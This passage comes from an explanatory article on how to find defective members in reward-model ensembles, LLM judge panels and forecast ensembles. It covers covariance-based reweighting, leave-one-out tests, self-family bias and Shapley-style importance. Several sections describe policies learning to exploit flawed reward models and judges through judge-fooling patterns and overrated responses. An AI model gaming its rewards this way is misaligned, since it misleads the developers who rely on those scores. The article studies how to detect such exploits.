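A developer can also aim the optimisation at one member. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a policy to find responses that a target reward model scores highly and that are unlike its training data. Searching only for disagreement could find responses that every reward model scores well but by different amounts, so the method also favours a very low score from a second reward model. This resembles giving the target a weight of +1 and the second member a weight of −1. In the three-response example, the ordinary and good responses then score 0, because the two members' scores for them cancel out,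 and the exploit scores 13. With the signs reversed, the exploit scores −13 and the search finds nothing, so running both searches shows which member gives the higher score. Someone still has to read the responses to decide whether that score is deserved.

### The local covariance law

The closest published experiments come from Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They ask why training on a combined reward often improves some objectives while others get worse. Their *local covariance law* says that one small training step of size η changes the average of objective m by approximately

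η·Cov(rₘ, R),

with the covariance calculated within each prompt and then averaged over prompts. For a weighted sum, Cov(rₘ, R) = Σ wⱼ Cov(rₘ, rⱼ), which adds up one row of the member-by-member matrix using the combination weights. An objective can therefore decline because a heavily weighted objective has a negative covariance with it. The covariance can also change sign as the policy changes, even if the objectives did not conflict at first.

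In the three-response example, the covariance between the sound member's score and the combined score starts at +0.22, so the first training steps raise the sound member's score. Under the optimised policy the covariance is −0.19, so further optimisation lowers the sound member's score.

Lu and Jiang tested nine algorithms for combining objectives, from fixed equal weights to methods that adjust the weights or combine the gradients of separate objectives. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, they rewarded correct answers, clear layout and brevity. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. The nine algorithms and their own method were each run on three small models. Interference appeared in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective that fell every time. Eighteen of the 19 runs were on two Qwen2.5 models, so interference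 depended heavily on the model.

They also trained one of these models on each objective alone, which shows what each reward does without the others:

| Training reward | Final accuracy | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 505 tokens |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 1,020 tokens |
| Brevity only | 0.000 | 2 tokens |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 113 tokens |

Brevity is a legitimate but narrow objective, and optimising it alone produced responses two tokens long. A terrible result from training on one member is therefore weak evidence that the member is defective.

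A negative covariance was an imperfect warning that a score would fall. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, a reward for helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of prompts, and it ended 0.04 below its starting value. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 0.50 to 0.36 although almost no prompts had a negative covariance. On a safety dataset, the average covariance for helpfulness was slightly negative, but the helpfulness score still rose from 0.39 to 0.72. Lu and Jiang attribute the missed declines to the law describing only a single update.

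Their method, COVER, uses a related covariance to adjust the weights. It measures how well each objective's reward agrees with the signal that drives the current update, and averages the result over recent batches. If the average is below a target, COVER raises that objective's weight. On MATH-500, with the highest target tested, accuracy fell 0.101 from its peak instead of 0.149, and final accuracy was 0.435 instead of 0.358. Accuracy's share of the total weight grew from 33% to 74%, and the score for brevity fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Targets of 0.15 and below gave no improvement. COVER also failed to prevent a collapse in summarisation, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four.

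Lu and Jiang built COVER to rebalance objectives that are all assumed to be legitimate, not to find defective ones. Nearly all their rewards are fixed rules, and they avoided LLM judges and learned preference models because scoring errors would add noise. If the ensemble had a defective member, COVER could help or harm. In the three-response example it would help by raising the weight of the sound member, which is losing out. But if four of five equally weighted members score q and the fifth is reversed and scores −q, the combined score is 0.6q. The reversed member then has a negative covariance with the combined score, so COVER would raise its weight.

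*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), another dynamic method, would make the opposite mistake in the three-response example. It gives more weight to rewards with a high standard deviation relative to their mean, on the reasoning that a policy has little left to learn from a reward with little spread. After we shift the sound member's scores so that none is negative, as SAW requires, the defective member would get about 87% of the weight on base-policy responses, because its rare 12s give it a wide spread. Neither a rising nor a falling weight identifies a defect, so a developer using such methods to find faults would have to record how the weights change and then investigate why.

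### Re-ranking, reweighting and retraining

A developer who wants to know how the ensemble would behave under new weights has three options, with very different costs.

| Method | Work for each new set of weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Re-rank stored responses | Arithmetic on stored scores | Can select only responses already in the store |
| Importance reweighting | Arithmetic on stored scores | Fails if the new policy is far from the one that wrote the samples |
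| Retrain the policy | A full training run, preferably several | Expensive, and results vary between runs |

**Re-ranking** reproduces best-of-n selection exactly for the stored candidates. In the three-response example, the exploit outranks the good response once the defective member's weight exceeds 2/13 (about 0.154). A batch of 100 base responses contains an exploit 63% of the time, so the developer would often see the problem. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-n depends only on how responses rank, so an exploit that already ranks first gains nothing if its score rises from 12 to 1,200. Training under a KL penalty does depend on the size of the score, so re-ranking can understate how strongly a policy would move towards an extremely overrated response.

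Drawing more candidates helps only if some of them contain the exploit. Afrin and Shihab prove a bound on how much the ensemble overrates the selected response when the members' errors have thin tails. The bound grows with the square root of log K, where K is the number of candidates, so going from 32 candidates to 12,500 raises its error term by only 65%. If that term is small, a rare response with an enormous score is far more extreme than the bound's assumptions allow.

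**Importance reweighting** estimates the average of any quantity f under a new policy as a weighted average over stored samples from an old one. If the ensemble weights change and b does not, each sample's weight is proportional to exp((R_new − R_old)/b), where R_old is the combined score the old policy was optimised against and R_new is the combined score under the new ensemble weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the method needs approximately exp(D) samples, where D is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old. At D = 10 that is about 22,000 samples. Most of the PPO runs of Coste and colleagues stayed below a KL divergence of 150 from their starting policy, but reweighting the starting policy's samples to match a policy at 150 would take about 10⁶⁵ samples.

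Reweighting samples is more reliable for estimating the effect of removing a defective member than the effect of adding one. Suppose a developer has trained with the defective member at a weight of 0.20. A thousand samples contain about 216 exploits, and reweighting to remove the member correctly shrinks their share to almost nothing. If the developer had instead trained without the member, only about one sample in 120,000 would be an exploit. A thousand samples would almost certainly contain none, so reweighting to add the member would make it look harmless. One training run with every member included can therefore give estimates for all the leave-one-out policies, which takes much less compute than training each of them.

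Those estimates can still miss an exploit that one member's scores were suppressing. If a sound member gives a certain kind of response very low scores, the policy rarely produces it, so the stored samples provide little evidence of what would happen without that member. The formula also describes an ideal policy that treats every prompt separately, whereas real training changes one set of parameters for all prompts. OpenAI applied its Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without that personality. Reweighting the responses to each prompt would not have predicted that spread.

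Retraining captures these effects because the policy writes new responses under the new weights. For a five-member ensemble, training once with all members and once without each member takes six runs, or 18 with three random seeds each. Repeats are needed because results can vary widely between seeds. On a 7-billion-parameter model trained with fixed equal weights, Lu and Jiang report a final accuracy of 0.299 with a standard deviation of 0.212 over three seeds. With that much variation, three runs could not reliably detect a 0.10 change in accuracy from removing a member.

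Each run also needs a measure of quality separate from the rewards. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) used one to test whether ordinary training exposes weaknesses in *process reward models*, which score the steps of a solution. It trained a small Qwen model on competition mathematics, using one process reward model at a time, and tracked both the average reward and the share of correct answers. A rise in reward without a matching rise in correct answers would reveal a weakness. A developer could do the same for an ensemble by recording each member's average score throughout training.

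Even retraining can miss an exploit if the policy almost never tries it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied this with GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from its base policy, or about one in 9,200, fell into any of 14 families of judge-fooling patterns. These rates were too low for exploitation to begin at the study's scale. A judge can therefore have a serious flaw that the policy exploits only in a longer training run.

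The study addresses this by multiplying how often the policy produces a pattern, how often the judge wrongly accepts it, and the number of responses in each training step. The product, called the pattern's *exposure*, is the average number of rewarded examples per step. With 1,000 responses per step, a pattern that appears once in 9,200 responses and that the judge always accepts would be rewarded about once every nine steps. In four runs, the researchers blocked one pattern by rule, as a developer might after finding an exploit, and used exposure to predict before training which pattern would take over. These predictions were right in three runs, while predictions based only on how often the judge accepted each pattern were wrong in all four.

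## What have leave-one-out tests of LLM judge panels found?

Removing one judge from a panel usually changes the result very little. Even when removing a judge improves the result, that does not show that the judge was bad.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama 4 models. In the main dataset, MNLI, judges decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI uses the same task with different sentences, and in AlphaNLI judges choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The panel's answer was the judges' most common answer.

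To see how far the judges' errors overlapped, Kohli marked every answer right or wrong and calculated the correlation between errors for all 36 pairs of judges. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

This formula rearranges the earlier one for the variance of a mean error. The average of k correlated judges has the same variance as the average of n_eff independent ones. On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. The equivalent numbers were 2.35 on SNLI and 2.48 on AlphaNLI. If φ stayed at 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges.

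Drawing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation between judges was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94.

The panel was right on 72.0% of MNLI items, and its best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli also simulated a panel whose judges made the same kinds of errors at the same rates, but independently, and this simulated panel scored about 94% on MNLI.

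Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number of votes does not predict a panel's accuracy. They compared two panels on the same 400 pairs of responses. Ten judges built from small open-weight models had 3.75 effective votes, and their majority was right on 60.3% of pairs (ties counted as errors). Three frontier judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, made far fewer errors but shared more of them. They had only 1.41 effective votes, but their majority was right on 93.3% of pairs.

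### Which removals helped?

Kohli removed each of the nine judges in turn on MNLI:

| Judge removed | Its own error rate | Change in panel accuracy (points) | Change in effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.4% | +1.3 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7% | +0.9 | −0.01 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 33.8% | +0.8 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | +0.7 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | +0.6 | +0.01 |
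| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.1% | +0.5 | +0.02 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.2% | −0.1 | −0.13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.9% | −0.3 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2% | −0.5 | −0.08 |

Removing one judge at a time raised accuracy in six of nine cases. No single judge was responsible for the correlation among the judges, since the effective number of votes stayed between 2.05 and 2.20 whichever judge was removed. Removing either of the two most accurate judges lowered accuracy, but the largest gain came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose error rate was almost exactly the panel's average of 32.5%.

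Removing a judge of ordinary accuracy can improve a panel, as a made-up example shows. Five judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. Judges A, B and C always give the same answer, while D and E make their errors independently. A, B and C win every vote, so the panel is also right 70% of the time. Without C, D and E can force a tie by both disagreeing with A and B, and accuracy rises to 74.2% if a coin toss settles ties. Removing B too leaves three independent judges and raises accuracy to 78.4%. Removing only D from the original panel changes nothing. A leave-one-out test would therefore point to A, B and C, even though each is as accurate as D or E and the fault is that the panel counts their shared answer three times.

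Something similar may explain the result for Gemini, whose errors had a correlation of 0.60 with Claude's and 0.52 with GPT-4o's. The effective number of votes does not confirm this, because removing Gemini lowered it by 0.04, which is what the formula predicts for removing an average judge. An average does not show that Gemini's errors overlapped heavily with those of some judges and very little with those of others (the correlation with Llama 4 Scout was 0.16).

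The gain is also weak evidence against Gemini for statistical reasons. It amounts to 13 more correct items out of 1,000, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 2.6 points. If no removal had any real effect, nine independent tests would still have a 37% chance of producing at least one interval that excluded zero. The actual tests were not independent because they shared the same items and full-panel score. If the full panel was slightly unlucky on these items, every removal would look a little better than it should. The rule for breaking ties among the remaining eight judges may also explain part of any change.

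Reweighting judges instead of removing them did little to improve accuracy. When Kohli weighted each judge by its measured accuracy, the panel's accuracy on MNLI rose from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weights that accounted for correlations between judges raised it to 72.4%, but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

Judges that make the same errors can also mask one another. Hossain and colleagues grouped their ten open-weight judges into clusters with correlated errors and removed one cluster at a time. This corrected 104 of the 319 items on which the majority was wrong. They did not test the removals on items where the majority was right, so the result doesn't show how many correct verdicts the removals would have overturned.

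### Panels that barely changed

In *Magis-Bench*, Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) used four LLM judges to rank 23 language models on 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for judicial posts. They measured the similarity of two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Removing any one judge left tau against the full panel's ranking at 0.976 or higher and moved no model more than two places. At most three of the 253 pairs of models therefore changed order.

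The test's design partly explains this stability, because each reduced panel keeps three of the full panel's four judges. The models also differed widely in quality, with average scores from 1.82 to 6.97 out of 10. Only a very unusual judge could change the order of two models separated by several points.

Many individual verdicts can change while the total changes little. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) replayed 378 player actions from a wargame in which a referee sets how hard each action is and a die roll decides whether it succeeds. With the die rolls held fixed, 40 outcomes changed when the median of a panel of four LLM judges replaced the rulebook as referee. Of these, 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures, so the number of successes rose by only 8.

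Dropping one judge from this panel changed 3.8% of outcomes. But this test reuses the stored rulings, so it doesn't measure how much they would vary if the judges ruled again. Single judges that were free to set the difficulty changed about 14% to 16% of their own outcomes when Epstein reran them. A leave-one-out test on stored scores can make a panel look more repeatable than it is.

Researchers can also test whether a study's conclusion depends on one judge. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) compared reports from AI teams with and without a manager that could send work back for revision. Five judges scored reports from the teams without such a manager higher for usefulness and clarity. The difference in usefulness remained statistically significant whichever judge they dropped. The difference in clarity had a p-value of 0.030 with all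 five judges, but dropping any one of three of the judges raised it to between 0.055 and 0.083, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

It's possible that none of those three judges is defective, because removing almost any supporting judge can move a result that close to the threshold across it. Surviving every removal doesn't show that a result is correct, either. In a small check on 20 pairs of reports, one human rater preferred the report from the team without the manager in 14 cases, but the other rater did so in only 7 of 19.

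### When the outlier has a defensible view

Removing a member can greatly improve a panel's agreement without making the panel more accurate. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Their agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.36 for the full panel, 0.76 without examiner A and 0.22 without examiner B.

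Someone who saw only these numbers would probably dismiss examiner A without knowing that A's disagreement came mainly from three answers that reached the right conclusion but did not cite the decisive section of the law. A gave them 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10, while B and C gave them between 6 and 8. The official grading rules do not cover this case, and the study treats both ways of scoring it as legitimate. On the other 12 answers, agreement among all three examiners was 0.73. The estimates are also rough because there were so few answers, and the 95% interval for the full panel ran from −0.09 to 0.71.

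Three LLM judges graded the same answers with an alpha of 0.77, and dropping any one judge kept it between 0.73 and 0.80. The LLM panel was more stable than the human panel because its members graded the disputed answers similarly. The researchers then tried 26 LLM judges, and none consistently graded those answers as A did. Adding more LLM judges to the human panel would have made A look more isolated without showing that A was wrong.

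### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may favour models from its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with four open-weight model families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. A judge from each family compared responses from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements. If a judge picked a different winner when the order changed, each response received half a point.

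Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others confounds favouritism with response quality. Across the four families, this measure of bias had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the family's responses. The Qwen judge gave Qwen responses an average of 0.620 points and other responses 0.460, but Qwen's responses were also the strongest overall. The Yi judge appeared to have no bias, giving Yi responses 0.497 and others 0.501, but Yi's responses were the weakest.

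The reason is visible in a simple model of the support that judge j gives to family c:

support = 0.5 + b_c + g_jc.

Here b_c is the general strength of family c's responses, and g_jc is any extra support judge j gives that family. A judge's general leniency has no effect, because every comparison divides one point between two responses. Both b and g sum to zero across the four families, so the other three families' values average minus one third of a family's own value. The obvious measure therefore equals (4/3)(b + g), which mixes quality with favouritism.

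The correction compares different judges on the same responses. Qwen responses received 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 on average from the other three. Yi responses received 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 on average from the others. Both differences are 7.6 points. This difference equals (4/3)g, so the strength of the responses cancels out. Responses from all four families scored higher with their own judge, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma), with an average of 6.7. On a subset of items with human labels, adjusting for which response people preferred did not shrink the effect.

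When judges give separate scores, those scores still reflect each judge's general leniency. In the Brazilian examination study, Gemini-3-Pro scored its own answers 0.62 points above the average of the other three judges, and scored Claude-4.5-Opus 0.68 points above the others' average. Pires and colleagues attribute the gap in Gemini-3-Pro's scores for its own answers to general leniency rather than favouritism.

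Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of one judge from each family with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. The outcome differed in 18.5% of pairwise comparisons. Judges favouring their own family probably doesn't account for all of this difference, since changing the judges also introduces other biases. Gemma's judge, for example, reversed its verdict in 78.8% of cases when the order of the responses changed. Removing one family's judge from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

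In the study's own leave-one-out test, removing the Qwen judge lowered the average same-family lift from 6.7 points to 3.7, while removing any other judge raised it to between 7.1 and 9.1. The Qwen judge therefore seems to cause much of the lift, although Gemma's corrected lift is larger.

The published averages suggest that removing the Qwen judge has a large effect because Qwen's responses are strong, rather than because its judge shows unusual favouritism. If Qwen's responses stay in the comparison after its judge is removed, the other three judges give their own families an average of 0.527 and all others, including Qwen, 0.491. That difference matches the reported 3.7 points apart from rounding, and the same calculation reproduces the figures for the other removals.

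### A stable ranking can be wrong

Leave-one-out tests cannot detect an error that all the judges share. If all four of the judges used by Pires and colleagues favoured long answers to the same degree, the ranking would be wrong but just as stable. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may reward length or a formal tone and miss subtle legal mistakes, and they had not yet checked the scores against human graders.

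Shared errors were common in the nine-judge study. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same problem in a sample of 84 confident errors by a cheaper kind of automated judge. The median of three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as the cheaper judge in at least 82 of them.

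The extreme case is a panel made by asking one model the same question several times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested such panels using Qwen3 models on pairs of responses designed to mislead judges. The errors of repeated samples had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so five samples amounted to barely more than one independent vote, and removing one would hardly ever change the verdict. With the smallest model, the majority of five samples chose the better response 48.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

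## What do forecast ensembles show about one member's contribution?

A member's contribution to a forecast ensemble depends on the other members' errors as well as its own, so an inaccurate forecaster can improve the combined forecast and an accurate one can add nothing.

Forecasting is a good field for studying one member's contribution because the outcomes become known. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, used data from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined forecasts from more than 90 research groups. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopted the combined forecasts as its official short-term forecasts. Within weeks of each forecast, researchers could use reported deaths to measure its error and the error it would have had without any given member.

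### Pools and scoring rules

A *linear pool* is the weighted average of probabilities described earlier. A *logarithmic pool* takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to sum to one. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as averaging the members' log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If two equally weighted forecasters give 90% and 50%, the linear pool gives 70% and the logarithmic pool gives 75%.

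The two pools differ most in how far one member can move them. Suppose four members give 90% and a fifth gives 0.01%. The linear pool gives 72% and the logarithmic pool gives 48%. If the fifth member lowers its forecast to one in a million, the linear pool stays at 72% but the logarithmic pool falls to 27%. A forecast of exactly zero forces the logarithmic pool to zero regardless of the other forecasts, so the logarithmic pool is risky if a member might be hostile.

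To measure a contribution, we also need a score. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, use a quadratic rule. For a yes-or-no event, the score is

100 − 100(1 − p)²,

where p is the probability given to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 100, and a forecast of 50% always scores 75. The rule is *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is q but reports p expects to lose 100[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²] points, and this loss is smallest when p = q.

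### Measuring a member's importance

Kim and colleagues define a member's *importance* as the score of the full ensemble minus the score of the ensemble without that member. Higher scores are better, so a positive importance means the member helped.

This is a leave-one-out test with an answer key. For n equally weighted members, let E be the ensemble's error (its forecast minus the outcome) and d the member's deviation from the ensemble. Removing the member changes the error to E − d/(n − 1), so under squared error

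importance = (E − d/(n − 1))² − E².

We can compute d from the forecasts alone, but we need the outcome to compute E. In the earlier five-member example, member 5's deviation on response A is 2.0 regardless of A's true quality, but the member's importance is −0.25 if the true quality is 0.5 and +2.25 if it is 3.0.

Kim and colleagues also split importance into parts. If e is the member's own error and S is the sum of the others' errors, their formula reduces to

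importance = −e²/n² − 2eS/n² + (2n − 1)S²/[n(n − 1)]².

The first term penalises the member's own inaccuracy. The second is positive when the member errs in the opposite direction from the others. The third depends only on the other members and is large when their errors are in the same direction. A member can therefore gain importance because the rest of the ensemble is poor.

The following made-up errors show how the terms combine for forecaster C in an ensemble of three.

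| Errors of A and B | Error of C | Own accuracy | Interaction | Others' errors | Importance of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 and −4 | +6 | −4.00 | +10.67 | +8.89 | +15.56 |
| −4 and −4 | −6 | −4.00 | −10.67 | +8.89 | −5.78 |
| −4 and +2 | −1 | −0.11 | −0.44 | +0.56 | 0 |

When C errs by +6, it is the least accurate of the three, with a squared error of 36 against 16 each for A and B, but adding it cuts the ensemble's squared error from 16 to 0.44. When C errs by −6, it is just as inaccurate alone, but adding it raises the ensemble's squared error from 16 to 21.8. When C errs by −1, it is the most accurate forecaster, but adding it changes nothing because its forecast is the average of the other two.

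Simulations by Kim and colleagues gave similar results for forecasts of a whole probability distribution. They fixed two forecasters' biases at −1 and −0.5 and varied the third's. A modest positive bias made the third forecaster the most important, because it offset the other two. Once the third's bias passed about +2, the forecaster with a bias of −1 became the most important, because it offset the third.

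One forecaster's excess caution can also offset the overconfidence of others. In another simulation, outcomes had a standard deviation of 1, but two forecasters gave distributions with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7. A third forecaster was far too cautious, with a standard deviation of 1.8, but including it gave the average a standard deviation of exactly 1.

### Averaging over every subset

Leave-one-out importance can understate the value of members that resemble each other. In the example where C errs by +6, removing either A or B raises the ensemble's squared error only from 0.44 to 1, so each has an importance of 0.56. But removing both leaves C alone, with a squared error of 36.

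The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, deals with this by averaging a member's contribution over every possible group of other members. The original formula includes the empty group, but Kim and colleagues leave it out because an ensemble with no forecasts has no score. They call the result an informal approximation to Shapley values. Their weights are equivalent to picking a random group size from 1 to n − 1, then a random group of that size.

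Adding A to B alone doesn't change the squared error, adding it to C alone cuts the error by 35, and adding it to both cuts the error by 0.56. Weighting these reductions by 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 gives A an average importance of 9.03. C's importance barely changes, from 15.56 under leave-one-out to 15.28 under the average. The average includes what A would add if B were missing, which leave-one-out leaves out.

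Each new member roughly doubles the number of ensembles, so ten members require 1,023, compared with 11 for leave-one-out. This still takes little computation when the forecasts are stored, but Kim and colleagues found that contributions to very small groups sometimes varied a great deal, which can make the average unstable.

### Results for COVID-19 forecasts

In their largest test, Kim and colleagues compared ten models that forecast weekly COVID-19 deaths in the 50 US states, one to four weeks ahead, over 109 weeks from November 2020. Each forecast had 23 quantiles, and the ensemble averaged the models' values at each quantile. They scored forecasts with the *weighted interval score*, which extends absolute error to a whole distribution. Lower scores are better, but the importance columns reverse the sign, so a positive value means that a model helped.

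| Model | Its own error score | Importance over all subsets | Leave-one-out importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPagano-RtDriven | 40.2 | 2.81 | 0.71 |
| Karlen-pypm | 41.2 | 3.11 | 0.92 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 42.8 | 1.87 | 0.17 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 45.8 | 1.06 | −0.21 |
| CU-select | 47.3 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| RobertWalraven-ESG | 49.8 | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 51.7 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 52.1 | 0.10 | −0.62 |
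| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 52.6 | −0.13 | −0.70 |
| PSI-DRAFT | 71.7 | −1.94 | −1.00 |

A model's leave-one-out importance mostly followed its own accuracy score, with a rank correlation of 0.83 calculated from these figures. The three least accurate models were also the three least important. Someone looking for a bad model could therefore have learned most of the same information by scoring each model separately.

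The exceptions were in the middle of the accuracy ranking, where MOBS-GLEAM_COVID came fourth but had a negative leave-one-out importance, while USC-SI_kJalpha came seventh and had a positive one. Kim and colleagues attribute such differences to how similar the models' errors were. Every model except PSI-DRAFT had a lower importance under leave-one-out than over all subsets, because it is harder for a model to add something new when nine others are already present.

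The handling of missing forecasts also affected the results. In the table, a model gets the worst available score whenever it failed to submit. When Kim and colleagues instead dropped those cases, the leave-one-out importance of MOBS-GLEAM_COVID rose to +0.10 and that of RobertWalraven-ESG to +0.12. PSI-DRAFT rose from −1.00 to −0.31, which left the hub's baseline as the most harmful member. A developer whose judges sometimes refuse to answer must also choose whether to penalize refusals or drop those cases, and the choice can change which judge looks worst.

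In a single week, the least accurate model can be the most important member of an ensemble. For deaths in Massachusetts in the week ending December 25, 2021, CovidAnalytics-DELPHI had an error score of 123.4, the worst of nine models, compared with 20.4 for Karlen-pypm. Yet CovidAnalytics-DELPHI was the most important member, because it was the only one that forecast too many deaths and so offset the others. One such week is weak evidence of skill, since a model that always forecast too many deaths would look valuable whenever the others forecast too few.

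### Importance is relative

*modelimportance* (Kim, Shandross and colleagues, 2026) presents a free R package that calculates both kinds of importance. It handles single-number forecasts, quantiles and probabilities for categories, and combines them with a mean, a median or a linear pool. When averaging over subsets, users can choose Shapley-style weights or weight every subset equally. With equal weights and many members, medium-sized subsets dominate the average because there are so many of them.

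The package also limits how much one extreme forecast can lower a member's score. It scores a categorical forecast by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is minus infinity if that probability was zero. One such score could outweigh all the member's other forecasts, so by default the package replaces any score below −10 with −10, the score for a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

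A worked example in the package's documentation shows why a negative importance does not prove a defect. Three models forecast 1,052, 1,072 and 1,226 weekly influenza hospitalisations in Texas, all far below the true number of 1,929. Under absolute error, their importances were −32.33, −22.33 and +54.67, which sum to zero apart from rounding. Importances always sum to zero under absolute error when the ensemble is a plain mean and every member errs in the same direction. Unless the errors are equal, at least one member must then have a negative importance, however good the members are.

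### Weighting forecasters by their contributions

Budescu and Chen used leave-one-out scores to set weights. They took forecasts of current events from a public website, where volunteers chose which questions to answer, and analysed the 420 people who had answered at least ten. Their *contribution-weighted model* has four steps:

1. For each event with a known outcome, score the crowd's average forecast with and without a given forecaster.
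2. Average the difference over all the events that this person answered. The result is the person's contribution.
3. Exclude everyone whose contribution is not positive.
4. Weight the remaining people in proportion to their contributions.

When testing the method on an event, they left that event out of the calculation of the weights. These were the average scores over 104 events:

| Method | Average score |
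|---|---|
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.26 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 86.46 |
| All 420 people, equal weights | 83.73 |
| The 220 people with the best past scores, weighted by those scores | 80.07 |
| All 420 people, weighted by past scores | 77.35 |

The contribution weights closed about 28% of the gap between the simple average and a perfect score of 100. Just excluding the other 200 people closed 17%, so choosing whom to include mattered more than fine-tuning the weights.

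Weighting people by their own past scores did worse than weighting everyone equally. Budescu and Chen argue that individual scores don't distinguish well between people when almost everyone is right, or almost everyone is wrong, about the same events. The volunteers also chose which questions to answer, which may have added to the problem because someone could earn a high score by answering easy ones. A contribution score compares each person with the crowd on the same events.

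The size of the gain is less certain. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the improvement was only 7%. On 90 new events, with weights updated after each outcome, the paper reports a 39% improvement. But the mean scores were 83.56 for the simple average and 87.90 for the contribution weights, which closes only 26% of the gap to a perfect score of 100. The contribution weights beat the simple average on 71 of the 90 events, though they did worse on economic questions.

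A second study used professional forecasts from the European Central Bank's quarterly survey. For inflation, weighting forecasters by contribution raised the average score from 57.86 to 60.97, closing about 7% of the gap to a perfect score of 100. An equal-weight average of the six best contributors scored 62.57. For economic growth, no method did better than giving every range of outcomes the same probability, so there was little expertise to find.

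In the inflation data, forecasters' contributions also differed from their accuracy. Of 76 regular forecasters, 15 scored worse than that uninformed guess on average but still made a positive average contribution. Budescu and Chen suggest that these forecasters relied on information that was useful only in some periods.

*Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, a set of slides by Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues on a later forecasting tournament, reports larger gains over the simple average, 48% to 64% in one year and 10% to 38% in the next. The smallest gains came from teams whose simple average already scored above 95. The slides also describe the method as robust to dishonest forecasters, based on simulations, but give no figures for this.

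Rewarding forecasters for their contributions encourages them to exaggerate. Suppose you believe an event has a 60% chance, and four other equally weighted forecasters say 50%. To bring the average to 60%, you have to report 100%. The quadratic rule is proper only when it scores your own forecast rather than the group's. This incentive doesn't affect stored forecasts, but training a judge to maximise its contribution could lead it to exaggerate its scores.

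### Removing experts from Cooke's classical model

A leave-one-out test can also recalculate the weights after each removal, instead of rescaling the old ones. *Cooke's classical model*, a method for combining expert opinions about quantities that are hard to measure, shows how much difference this can make. Experts estimate both the unknown quantities and *seed variables*, related quantities whose true values the analysts know or will learn. For each quantity, an expert gives three values that they believe the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

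Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, describe how the seed variables determine the weights. If the expert's stated chances are right, the true values should fall into the four ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. For N seed variables, with observed shares sᵢ and expected shares pᵢ, the test statistic is

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

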